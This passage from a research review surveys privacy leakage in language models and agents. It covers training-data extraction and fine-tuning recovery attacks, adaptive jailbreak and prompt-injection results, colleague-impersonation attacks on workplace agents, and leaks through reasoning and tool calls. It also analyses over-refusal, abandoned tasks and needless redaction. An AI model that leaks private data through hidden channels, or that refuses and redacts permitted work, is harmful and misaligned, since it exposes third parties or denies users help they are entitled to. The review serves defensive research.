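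ChatGPT was an early example. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation. When given random snippets of text, the chat model seemed to have memorised very little. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to long passages copied from the web, compared with at least 0.85% for the other model. But the researchers then found a type of repetitive task that made the chat model depart from its usual behaviour, and they extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. They checked some of the outputs for personal data and found that 16.9% of those contained personal data the model had memorised.

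They also took 1,000 of the longest extracted passages and gave both models everything except the last 50 tokens. The chat model completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, and the sibling completed 75%. The chat model had already produced all 1,000 passages under attack, so its training had hidden the text well enough that a tester who relied on ordinary prompts would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't there.

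That attack no longer works, but Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe another in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. They fine-tuned ChatGPT to continue text instead of chatting, and extracted training data in more than 23% of attempts. These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

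In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three chat models on 1,052 obscure factual questions. Before and after training, they asked each model for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails, leaving out addresses that anyone could guess from the person's name.

| Model | Addresses recalled: before | After | Refusal rate: before | After |
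|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

After the training, DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled more than twice as many addresses but refused exactly as often as before, so a developer who tracked only refusals would have missed the increase. The models never produced any of the 100 invented addresses that the researchers used as a check, so they weren't just guessing more freely.

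The "after" figures come from the point in training where recall was highest, so they are close to a worst case. The paper describes the training questions as free of personal information, but its sample question asks for a named person's birthday, so the training may have rewarded recalling details about people, not only general facts. The test also covers only one type of data from one company. Still, the result suggests that developers should repeat their leakage tests after any later training, even if that training looks harmless.

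Someone who can fine-tune a model may be able to deliberately recover memorised data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, trained small models on pairs of names and email addresses, then on unrelated text until they recalled fewer of the pairs. They then had each model guess some addresses and fine-tuned it on its most probable guesses. Recall rose by 6 to 21 percentage points, although the researchers supplied no real addresses for this step. In one comparison, the same fine-tuning raised recall from 42% to 63% in a model previously trained on the pairs, but did not raise it in a matched model that hadn't been. The effect was much weaker when the pairings were random, so part of it probably depends on regular patterns in the addresses.

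Training to refuse can still help against leaks of memorised data. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) found in *Decomposed Trust* that the chat versions of Llama 2 leaked far less of the Enron data than the base versions, even when the prompt included more of the original email. Further fine-tuning on maths or programming had no consistent effect on leakage, which is consistent with the data still being in the model.

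A brief literature search found no study that trains a model on generated prompts to protect memorised personal data and reports leakage before and after. Nie and colleagues' attacker extracted training text in 5.9% of queries, but they tested their defence only on system prompts. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) comes close. It uses extraction attacks to find the personal data a model has memorised, but then edits the model instead of training it to refuse.

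The nearest match is a study by Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned small models on material that included German hospital records, then tested whether the models would complete a passage with the patient's name. One of their defences was preference training, with the original text as the rejected reply and a version with the personal data masked as the preferred one. This gave a fairly reliable balance between privacy and performance. However, the training pairs came from the documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker model could have found the leaks without access to those documents.

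### What can remove or limit memorised data

Deduplication removes repeated text before training, because models are much more likely to memorise text they see many times. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports only slightly less extractable text in models trained on deduplicated data, and attributes this to deduplication that was too coarse. Deduplication also can't protect a number that appeared only once. In the hospital records, how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues could extract it.

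Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. During training, the developers cap the influence of each example and add random noise to the updates. If *D* and *D′* are two training sets that differ in one record, and *M* is the training procedure, then for every set *S* of possible outcomes

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller *ε* or *δ* gives stronger protection. Szep and colleagues used values of *ε* from 2 to 8, with *δ* at 0.00001. Suppose an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting the plumber's number out of a model that had never seen it. If the number was in one training record, the formula caps the attacker's chance at about 17 in a million when *ε* is 2 and about 3,000 in a million when *ε* is 8.

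This cap holds for every possible prompt, which refusal training can't guarantee. But it covers one record at a time, so it is weaker for a number that appears on 50 web pages. If developers apply it only during fine-tuning, as Szep and colleagues did, it doesn't cover anything the model memorised earlier. On one set of hospital records, it reduced the number of patient names the model produced by more than 60%, the best result of any method on that data. However, the training was unstable, and results varied a lot between runs.

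Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces particular text. Szep and colleagues tested a version that lowers the scores of the words to be forgotten and trains the model to match the adjusted scores. When they unlearned one group of names and measured leakage on another, the method still worked well. This suggests that at least part of the effect was a general tendency to avoid producing names, which is closer to refusing to give the names than to deleting them from the model.

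Even so, unlearning seems to make recovery harder. The fine-tuning attack in *Sleeping Secrets* became much less effective after explicit unlearning, although Li and colleagues cite research in which later fine-tuning restored unlearned information. The surest way to keep the plumber's number out of a model is to remove it from the data before training, which requires developers to find it.

### Attackers who adapt

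Developers can only train on attacks they have found. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could adapt to each defence and had plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

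Three of the 12 defences relied on training the model against attacks. One of these, Meta-SecAlign, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. In their adaptive tests of PIPETTE, He and colleagues had found it much harder to break, with the better of two search programs succeeding on 12.5% of tasks. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but one attacker's low success rate is weak evidence that a stronger attacker would fail.

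Nasr and colleagues think these defences failed because the developers trained on fixed or weak attacks. They note that in research on images, training has produced real robustness only when developers kept searching for new attacks during it, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for. This supports repeated rounds and self-play over a single round of training, but doesn't guarantee that they will work. Another of the 12 defences, a detector called Data Sentinel, was trained with a min-max method, and the adaptive attack still got past it every time.

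The paper covers harmful requests and hijacked agents in general and has no separate result for private data. Its attackers also had advantages that an outsider might lack, such as seeing a filter's confidence scores. But human attackers with limited feedback did at least as well. On a selected set of scenarios, more than 500 competition participants together broke every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

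One reply is that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. If retraining removes the easy attacks, an attacker has to spend more time and money, and may give up or get caught. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study this benefit, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. In their view, a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of graphics cards is not secure in the way encryption is. That standard is reasonable for a bank's records, but a small shop may only need an attack to cost more than the data is worth.

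There is little direct evidence on how much harder retraining makes it to find a successful prompt. As a rough guide, paid attackers in the IH-Challenge study averaged about 90 attempts per success against the original model and about 440 against the trained one. A fivefold increase would put off many people, but it matters much less to someone who automates the attempts. An attacker can also reuse a successful prompt until the developers retrain the model, so finding one may allow many thefts.

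### Giving attackers equal budgets

To measure an attacker's effort fairly, researchers have to count everything the attacker uses. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) does this in testing whether four cooperating attackers extract more private data than one. In its simulations, an agent takes part in a work chat and can look up a confidential record. For example, a nurse's agent is allowed to discuss why a referral failed but must not post the patient's name or address. The attackers pose as colleagues and try to get the agent to post any of five protected details.

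A team of four attackers shared 200,000 tokens per run, the same budget as a single attacker. The team's budget also covered its private planning and a model that chose who would speak next. If each member had received 200,000 tokens, the team could have done better just by making more attempts, and the researchers might have credited teamwork for the improvement.

| Agent under attack | Runs with a leak: one attacker | Four attackers | Runs in which the agent looked up protected data: one attacker |
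|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 95.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |

One attacker did at least as well as four against every model, but the method of counting computation affects this result. Each call to an attacker model counted the whole conversation so far towards a limit, so four attackers reading the same messages reached the limit sooner. This is a fair measure of computation, but a company that cares about the number of suspicious messages might want to compare one attacker with four at an equal number of those instead.

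The choice of model mattered far more than the number of attackers. The only defence Farajidizaji and colleagues tested was a written confidentiality policy, so their results don't show what training achieves. But their approach to budgets would suit a test that compares a model before and after training. The attacker should get the same total budget against both versions, including failed attempts and any training of the attacker itself.

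Muse Glimmer 30B leaked in none of its 336 runs, but a model that leaks about 1% of the time could also get that result by chance.

### Leaks outside the final answer

A nurse's agent may need to read a patient's record to do its work, so looking up protected data is not in itself a leak. But once the agent has read the record, it can leak the data in places that a test of the final answer doesn't cover. For example, it might put the patient's diagnosis into a web search and then leave it out of the reply. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) lists the text an agent sends to its tools, and tool results that repeat private data, among the places where leaks can occur.

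The training also does not prevent leaks in a model's reasoning text. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), reviewers checked 4,000 responses from four models. Private conclusions appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 2,855 cases, only in the reasoning in 440, and only in the answer in 402. Checking only the answers would have missed 12% of the responses that leaked.

The undercount can be much larger. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested systems in which several agents work together. In 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7%), private data leaked into the agents' messages to each other or their stored memory, but not into the final output. The paper says that output tests miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs. The share of leaking runs would be higher unless every run leaked.

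Reasoning can also make a model look safer than it is. When Otroshi Shahreza turned on reasoning in Qwen3 8B, leaks in the final answer fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked in either the reasoning or the answer. Olmo 3 7B Think copied protected records into up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. Some models also translated the records into English as they reasoned, and a plain text search would miss those translations.

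How much a leak in the model's reasoning matters depends on who can read it. A company can hide the reasoning from users, but a summary shown in its place may leak too. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave away a password in its answers to unauthorised users, but often did so in the summaries of its reasoning that Google provided. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop an agent from sending private data to a tool.

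Developers could extend the training to these channels by checking everything the model wrote and did, and lowering the reward for any leak. They might need different training examples for each channel. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) analysed 200 leaks and found that those in the reasoning mostly came from the model mechanically recalling data it had seen, while those in answers involved more complicated misjudgements. Telling a model to keep personal data out of its reasoning did not significantly reduce hidden leaks in any model Otroshi Shahreza tested.

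### Limits that don't depend on the model's judgement

Training only makes an agent less likely to leak private data, while limiting its access prevents it from leaking data it can't read, however it behaves. For example, if a shop's assistant can see delivery dates but not addresses, no prompt can make it reveal an address unless the address is also stored somewhere it can read. However, many agents need access to private data to do their jobs.

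Information-flow control addresses this by letting the agent read private data but restricting where it can send that data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind, FlowSeal, which works in four steps.

1. Each protected record gets a label that says who owns it and who may receive it.
2. When the agent reads a protected record, the system marks whatever the agent writes afterwards as possibly based on it.
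3. A program outside the model stops every outgoing message or edit before it takes effect.
4. The program lets the text through to approved recipients and blocks it for banned ones. For anyone else, a separate model compares the text with the protected records and answers "safe" or "blocked".

With *ℓ* for the level of secrecy, *c* for the text and *d* for its destination, the release rule is

$$\ell(c)\sqsubseteq\ell(d)\quad\text{or}\quad \text{declassify}(c,d)=\text{SAFE}$$

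The first part means that the destination is cleared for text at that level, and "declassify" is the separate model's check. Shim and colleagues prove that under this rule, nothing based on a protected record can reach an unauthorised destination unless the checking model makes a mistake. Even if an attacker convinces the agent that sharing a diagnosis is routine office work, the program will still stop the message.

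They compared FlowSeal with several prompt-based defences, including the strict instructions produced by Zhang and Yang's search. They also designed three new types of attack to get around such instructions. The table shows the share of private items leaked.

| Type of attack | Zhang and Yang's strict prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the disclosure as shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Gets the agent to reveal facts by what it leaves unchanged | 75.6% | 2.3% |
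| Separates the request from the place of disclosure | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal's agent also completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 44.7% for the strict prompt. Without the outside program, leakage under the first attack rose from 0.5% to 28.4%. When the researchers replaced the checking model with a rule that blocked all text to unknown recipients, the agent completed no ordinary tasks.

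The proof depends on the labels and the checker. An unlabelled record gets no protection, and the checker is itself a language model that sometimes misses paraphrases. Attackers can't interact with it directly, but they can influence the text it judges. The three new attacks targeted the older defences, and a search for weaknesses in the checker might find more effective ones. Shim and colleagues also left prompt injection out of their threat model. They did not compare FlowSeal with a trained agent, so it is unclear how much combining the two approaches would help.

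FlowSeal's caution also leads its agent to withhold information it should share. In tests where the owner of the data would consent if asked, the agent shared only 32.7% of the items it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. But it still asked 0.71 times per run, compared with about once for the others, which seems too small a difference to explain the whole gap.

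## Over-refusal: how it arises, how it is measured and what reduces it

Training on privacy-leaking prompts makes over-refusal more likely, because nearly all of those prompts mention something private. Developers can reduce the problem by also training on legitimate requests that resemble them. However, most measurements of over-refusal cover dangerous topics rather than personal data.

### How a model learns the topic instead of the wrong

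If every training example that mentions an address or a password ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse any request that mentions them, no matter who is asking. It will then also refuse the legitimate requests in this table.

| Legitimate request | Request to decline | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks which address a shop has for her | She asks which address it has for her neighbour | Whose data it is |
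| A visitor asks for a hospital's phone number | He asks for a patient's phone number | Whose number it is |
| A user asks for a summary of her inbox | A planted instruction asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger | Where the data goes |
| An employee asks how to reset his password | He asks for a colleague's password | Whether the answer contains a secret |

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied this effect for harmful requests in general in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. One of their training examples was a request for how to break into an office filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part, which produced a request about getting documents from the cabinet legally and securely. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without built-in refusals declined 3.63% of these harmless versions. After training only on harmful requests paired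 with refusals, it declined every harmless version.

Adding ordinary instructions from an unrelated dataset and weighting the refusals at only 0.2 in the loss reduced the refusal rate to 71.37%. The model refused less often as the wording moved further from the training examples. But it had evidently learned to refuse something broader than particular words, because it still refused 45.38% of the vaguest versions, and the vaguest version of the filing-cabinet example no longer mentioned a cabinet.

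Over-refusal can also appear early in training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small Qwen model during safety training and found that its probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases. A developer who stops training as soon as leakage looks low might therefore release the model while over-refusal is still high.

Explaining why a request is legitimate may not reduce refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that claims of legal authority could make small models refuse more, and it cites a similar result for explicit authorisation in cybersecurity. Training on leaking prompts could make this worse, because many of the attacks that Wen and colleagues found rely on false claims of authority. A model trained on them may learn to distrust a real doctor or court clerk who explains why she needs a record.

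### Refusals, abandoned tasks and needless redaction

Suppose Tomasz asks an agent to book his grandmother a taxi to a hospital appointment. The taxi firm needs her name, her address and the time, but not her diagnosis. The agent could fail him in several ways without leaking anything.

| Failure | What the agent does | How a test can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | Says it can't share another person's address | Read the reply |
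| Abandoned task | Opens the appointment letter, sees medical information and stops | Check whether a booking exists |
| Needless redaction | Books the taxi but leaves out the address | Check whether the booking contains everything the driver needs |

Needless redaction is the easiest failure to miss, because the agent appears to have done what Tomasz asked. Tamber and colleagues caught this kind of failure by having annotators mark useful information that a response left out. An agent can also abandon a task because of something outside the model. For example, Wen and colleagues' guard kept blocking messages until the agent shared nothing.

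Even outright refusals are hard to count automatically. Many studies, including the one by Xue and colleagues, search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared this kind of search with two judge models on 7,664 prompts. The search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges gave it 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. For Claude Opus 5, which tended to refuse more conversationally, the search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

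### Why general accuracy tests miss the problem

General tests, such as the maths and sentiment tests that Nie and colleagues ran after LeakAgent training, are a poor measure of how often a model refuses legitimate requests for personal data.

After one version of Xue and colleagues' training, the Llama model refused 0.99% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, but 59.21% of a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. A developer who tested the model only on maths would have missed this problem. General tests do catch extreme cases, though. Another version of the same model refused 95.75% of the maths problems.

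A better test for privacy uses pairs of requests that differ only in whether the disclosure is appropriate, so a model has to treat the two differently to do well. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar pairs, in which one request tells the model to send someone a third party's private information and the other tells it to send a professional update that contains none. The paper found that models refused fewer of the privacy-violating requests when they had to act through a tool, so results from chat may not apply to agents.

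The harmless request in that test is fairly easy because it includes a statement that it contains nothing private. Tomasz's request is harder because the agent has to disclose his grandmother's address to complete it.

### What current benchmarks measure

XSTest, one of the older over-refusal benchmarks, has 250 handwritten safe prompts. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, and researchers often use a harder subset of about 1,300. Both include some privacy questions, but those in XSTest are about public figures and fictional characters, and don't test whether an agent will share personal information when a task requires it, such as giving a taxi driver an address.

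In August 2026, Jordan ran these and other benchmarks on six models. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model refused, counting only replies that both judge models labelled as refusals. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts that models tend to treat as suspicious.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
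| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |

XSTest no longer distinguishes these models because it is too easy. The other two sets still produce many refusals, but they contain prompts chosen to cause refusals, so their refusal rates are much higher than in everyday use. None of the results has a separate figure for privacy.

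The table omits most of the over-refusals for Claude Opus 5. A separate filter run by Anthropic blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, almost three times as many as the model itself refused. Retraining the model would not change what the filter blocks, so a developer needs to know whether refusals come from the model or the filter.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses newly generated questions instead of old ones. Its over-refusal test has 684 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, many of them based on Wikipedia articles. Two people checked a sample of 200, and both labelled 198 of them safe. The benchmark also tests harmful requests and privacy, so researchers can compare all three.

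| Model | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests handled safely | Personal details withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 55.5% | 40.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.8% | 93.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.8% | 96.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.9% | 99.1% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.8% | 99.3% | 52.0% |

Models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.836 (where 1 is a perfect match). But the trade-off isn't fixed, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost as safe as its predecessor and answered far more of the harmless questions. Refusing a lot didn't guarantee privacy. Qwen3.5-27B refused 16% of harmless questions and had the lowest privacy score of these five models, partly because the test counted details in its visible reasoning even when the final answer left them out.

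The privacy test has a more serious weakness. It gives the model a medical or legal text containing invented personal details, and many of its tasks are ordinary ones, such as paraphrasing a patient's record. If the patient's phone number appears in the new version, the test counts a leak, even though a user who asks for a paraphrase may well want the number kept.

GPT-5 mini repeated personal details in 93.4% of the rewriting tasks, but never did so when acting as a database agent with a strict privacy policy. Deniz and colleagues treat this as a weakness that an overall score would hide. If privacy depends on context, however, it could be roughly the right behaviour. Training a model to get full marks on this test might teach it to redact details its users need.

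*MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark for models that read images, reports refusal rates by type of personal information but mostly treats a high rate as a sign of good protection. A useful privacy benchmark would count refusals of harmless requests separately from responses that leak private information.

For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues give no over-refusal figure at all.

### How the share of attacks changes the verdict

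A small rise in wrongful refusals can affect more people than a large fall in leakage, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose, hypothetically, that an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 seek private data that the requester should not have. If training cuts leakage on those 100 from 60% to 6% but raises wrongful refusals on the other 9,900 from 1% to 4%, there are 54 fewer leaks and 297 more wrongful refusals.

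| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 60 | 6 | 54 fewer |
| Wrongful refusals | 99 | 396 | 297 more |

The training adds 5.5 wrongful refusals for every leak it prevents. If every failed attack ends in a refusal, the trained model refuses 490 requests, and about four in five of those refusals are mistakes.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful each error is and how common attacks are. Let *a* be the share of requests that are attacks, *H*<sub>leak</sub> the average harm of a leak and *H*<sub>refusal</sub> the average harm of a wrongful refusal. The training does more good than harm if

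$$0.54\,a\,H_{\text{leak}}\;>\;0.03\,(1-a)\,H_{\text{refusal}}$$

The 0.54 is the fall in leakage and the 0.03 is the rise in wrongful refusals. Rearranging gives the point at which the two sides balance:

$$\frac{H_{\text{leak}}}{H_{\text{refusal}}}\;=\;\frac{1-a}{18\,a}$$

| Share of requests that are attacks | Leaks prevented per 10,000 requests | Wrongful refusals added | How many times worse a leak must be |
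|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.54 | 300 | 556 |
| 0.1% | 5.4 | 300 | 56 |
| 1% | 54 | 297 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 540 | 270 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2,700 | 150 | 0.06 |

A diagnosis leaked by a hospital's AI assistant could easily be 56 times worse than a refusal that sends someone to the reception desk. But if a shop's AI assistant knows only delivery dates, a leak may be hardly worse than a refusal, and the same training would be a mistake unless attacks were very common.

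The last row resembles many benchmarks, in which about half the tests are attacks. On such a benchmark, a 54-point fall in leakage seems to far outweigh a 3-point rise in refusals. To predict how the model will perform in practice, developers need to estimate how often real users attack it.

The calculation also counts each request separately, but attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds 60% of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. An attacker who succeeds 6% of the time needs about 45 attempts to have the same chance. The training therefore prevents most leaks only if attackers give up or someone stops them.

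Legitimate users can also retry a refused request, but this may not help. Jordan took refused prompts that were not clearly harmful and sent them to each model four more times. By the main measure, only 2% to 15% of these prompts, depending on the model, got both refusals and answers. Looser measures gave higher figures, but Jordan still describes a first refusal as usually stable.

### Training on matched legitimate requests

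The most direct remedy is to train the model on both halves of pairs like those in the first table. The best evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained GPT-5-Mini partly on secret-keeping tasks and found that it did much worse on harmless requests when they left out the harmless lookalikes.

Xue and colleagues tested whether the legitimate examples need to resemble the harmful ones. They compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 examples made from the harmless parts of the harmful requests.

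| Training of the Llama model | Harmless OR-Bench questions refused | Maths problems refused | Harmful SorryBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.83% | 0% | 85.71% |
| Refusals and 22,000 general examples | 99.85% | 95.75% | 1.36% |
| Refusals and 248 matched examples | 59.21% | 0.99% | 7.95% |

The matched examples worked much better although there were far fewer of them, and results were similar for a Qwen model. But the general examples left the Llama model refusing almost everything, so doing better was not difficult. The model trained on matched examples still refused more than three times as many harmless questions as it had before any safety training. It also answered more harmful requests than the model trained on general examples.

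Reducing refusals of safe prompts often seems to make models answer more unsafe ones too. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested several ways to reduce refusals in four Llama models without retraining them, such as rephrasing the user's request. Every method made the models answer more safe prompts and also more unsafe ones, although the trade-off was weaker in the newer models.

Developers also have to make sure that the legitimate examples don't include attacks. One attack in the GPT-Red paper asks for a search pattern to check that a secret PIN has not appeared anywhere. A working pattern would contain the PIN, even though the request sounds like one for help with security. Including this request among the legitimate examples would teach the model to leak secrets.

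### Rewarding completed tasks

PIPETTE and GPT-Red both reward the target for finishing the user's task, and PIPETTE's agents did about as well on ordinary tasks after training as before. This kind of reward discourages the target from refusing or abandoning tasks. It also discourages needless redaction, but only if the check covers the information the result must contain. For example, a program that only checks that a taxi booking exists would reward the agent for a booking without an address.

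This works best when the task is clear and a program can check the outcome. It gives less guidance when someone asks only for a secret, since there is no legitimate task to complete. It also doesn't help much with open-ended conversations, where one person may want a short answer and another a detailed one.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI has developed a method that can reward a useful reply even when the model can't do what the user asked. Traditional refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable, then either comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, train the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a limited answer, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests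 alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each from 0 to 1. A reply can score well on helpfulness without doing what the user asked if it offers a good alternative.

One example is the man who asked when Mara's lamp would arrive and also asked for her address. His case might look like this, with invented scores.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
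|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date and explains that the courier already has the address | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Declines both requests but refers him to the delivery team | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Refuses without explanation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gives the date and the address | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The reward rightly favours partial help over a blanket refusal. But a leak scores no lower than a useless answer, which could encourage the model to risk leaking data. If there were a 50% chance that the judge would accept the address as safe, revealing it would have an expected reward of 0.5, more than the 0.4 for referring the man elsewhere. *PrivAct* avoids this by giving leaks a negative reward, which seems a better choice because nobody can take back leaked data.

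Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe completions in two otherwise identical models. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, including requests for other people's private data. The safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, and safer on prompts that could be either. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

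Its safe answers were also more helpful, but the gain depended on the type of prompt. Helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4 for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from better refusals, so the experiment is only modest evidence that safe completions reduce wrongful refusals.

Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, but those comparisons covered only illegal behaviour. For private data, the paper's main text reports that helpfulness improved but gives no separate figure.

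The method may also be harder to apply to privacy. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever reads them, so a judge can assess much of the risk from the answer alone. But giving out Mara's address is a leak if the lamp buyer gets it and a correct answer if the courier does. The judge still has to determine who is asking and why, which is the difficult part of the original problem.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards offering explanations and alternatives when it refuses, without changing which prompts it refuses. This would make wrongful refusals less frustrating but would not prevent them.

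### When some over-refusal is worth accepting

Over-refusal is easiest to justify when a leak is irreversible. If an assistant reveals the new address of someone hiding from a violent former partner, no later correction will make it secret again, whereas a wrongly refused user can often ask a human instead. The user also gets the benefit of a helpful answer, while the risk may fall on someone who was never part of the conversation.

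A refusal, like a leak, can cause irreversible harm. For example, a paramedic who can't get a patient's allergies in time may give the wrong drug. Wrongful refusals are also easy to overlook, because people who give up on an assistant seldom report why, while a serious leak may make the news. And if an assistant refuses too often, its users may paste the same records into another chatbot with weaker protection.

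Developers could accept more wrongful refusals for sensitive data such as home addresses and diagnoses than for delivery dates, and give refused users a quick way to reach a person. An agent that is unsure could show the user exactly what it is about to send and ask for approval. This would work for Tomasz's taxi, since he can see that the driver needs the address, but it wouldn't protect against a user who is the attacker. A few records would be disastrous to expose, and keeping those out of the agent's reach is safer than making it refuse more of everything.
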